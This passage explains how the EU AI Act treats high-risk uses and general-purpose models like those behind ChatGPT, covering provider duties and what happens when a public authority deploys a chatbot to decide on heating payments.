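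The Act does require the European Commission to consider whether people can realistically opt out of a use when adding it to the high-risk list. Once a use is on the list, whether they can opt out matters much less. But a list lets suppliers look up their duties in advance, whereas two officials applying the Council's scale might well disagree.

Neither approach works well for the models behind ChatGPT, because the same model can write a birthday poem or assess a claim for benefits. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for companies that provide such models. Providers must document the model, inform businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties depend mainly on what the model can do,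 unlike the Council's rule, which depends on how it is used.

If the authority set up a general chatbot to decide on heating payments, it would give the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under the Act, the authority would then count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the supplier's duties as well as its own. Where the same corporate group makes the chatbot and its underlying model, the EU's AI Office generally supervises that group, while national supervisors remain responsible for outside users such as a German authority.
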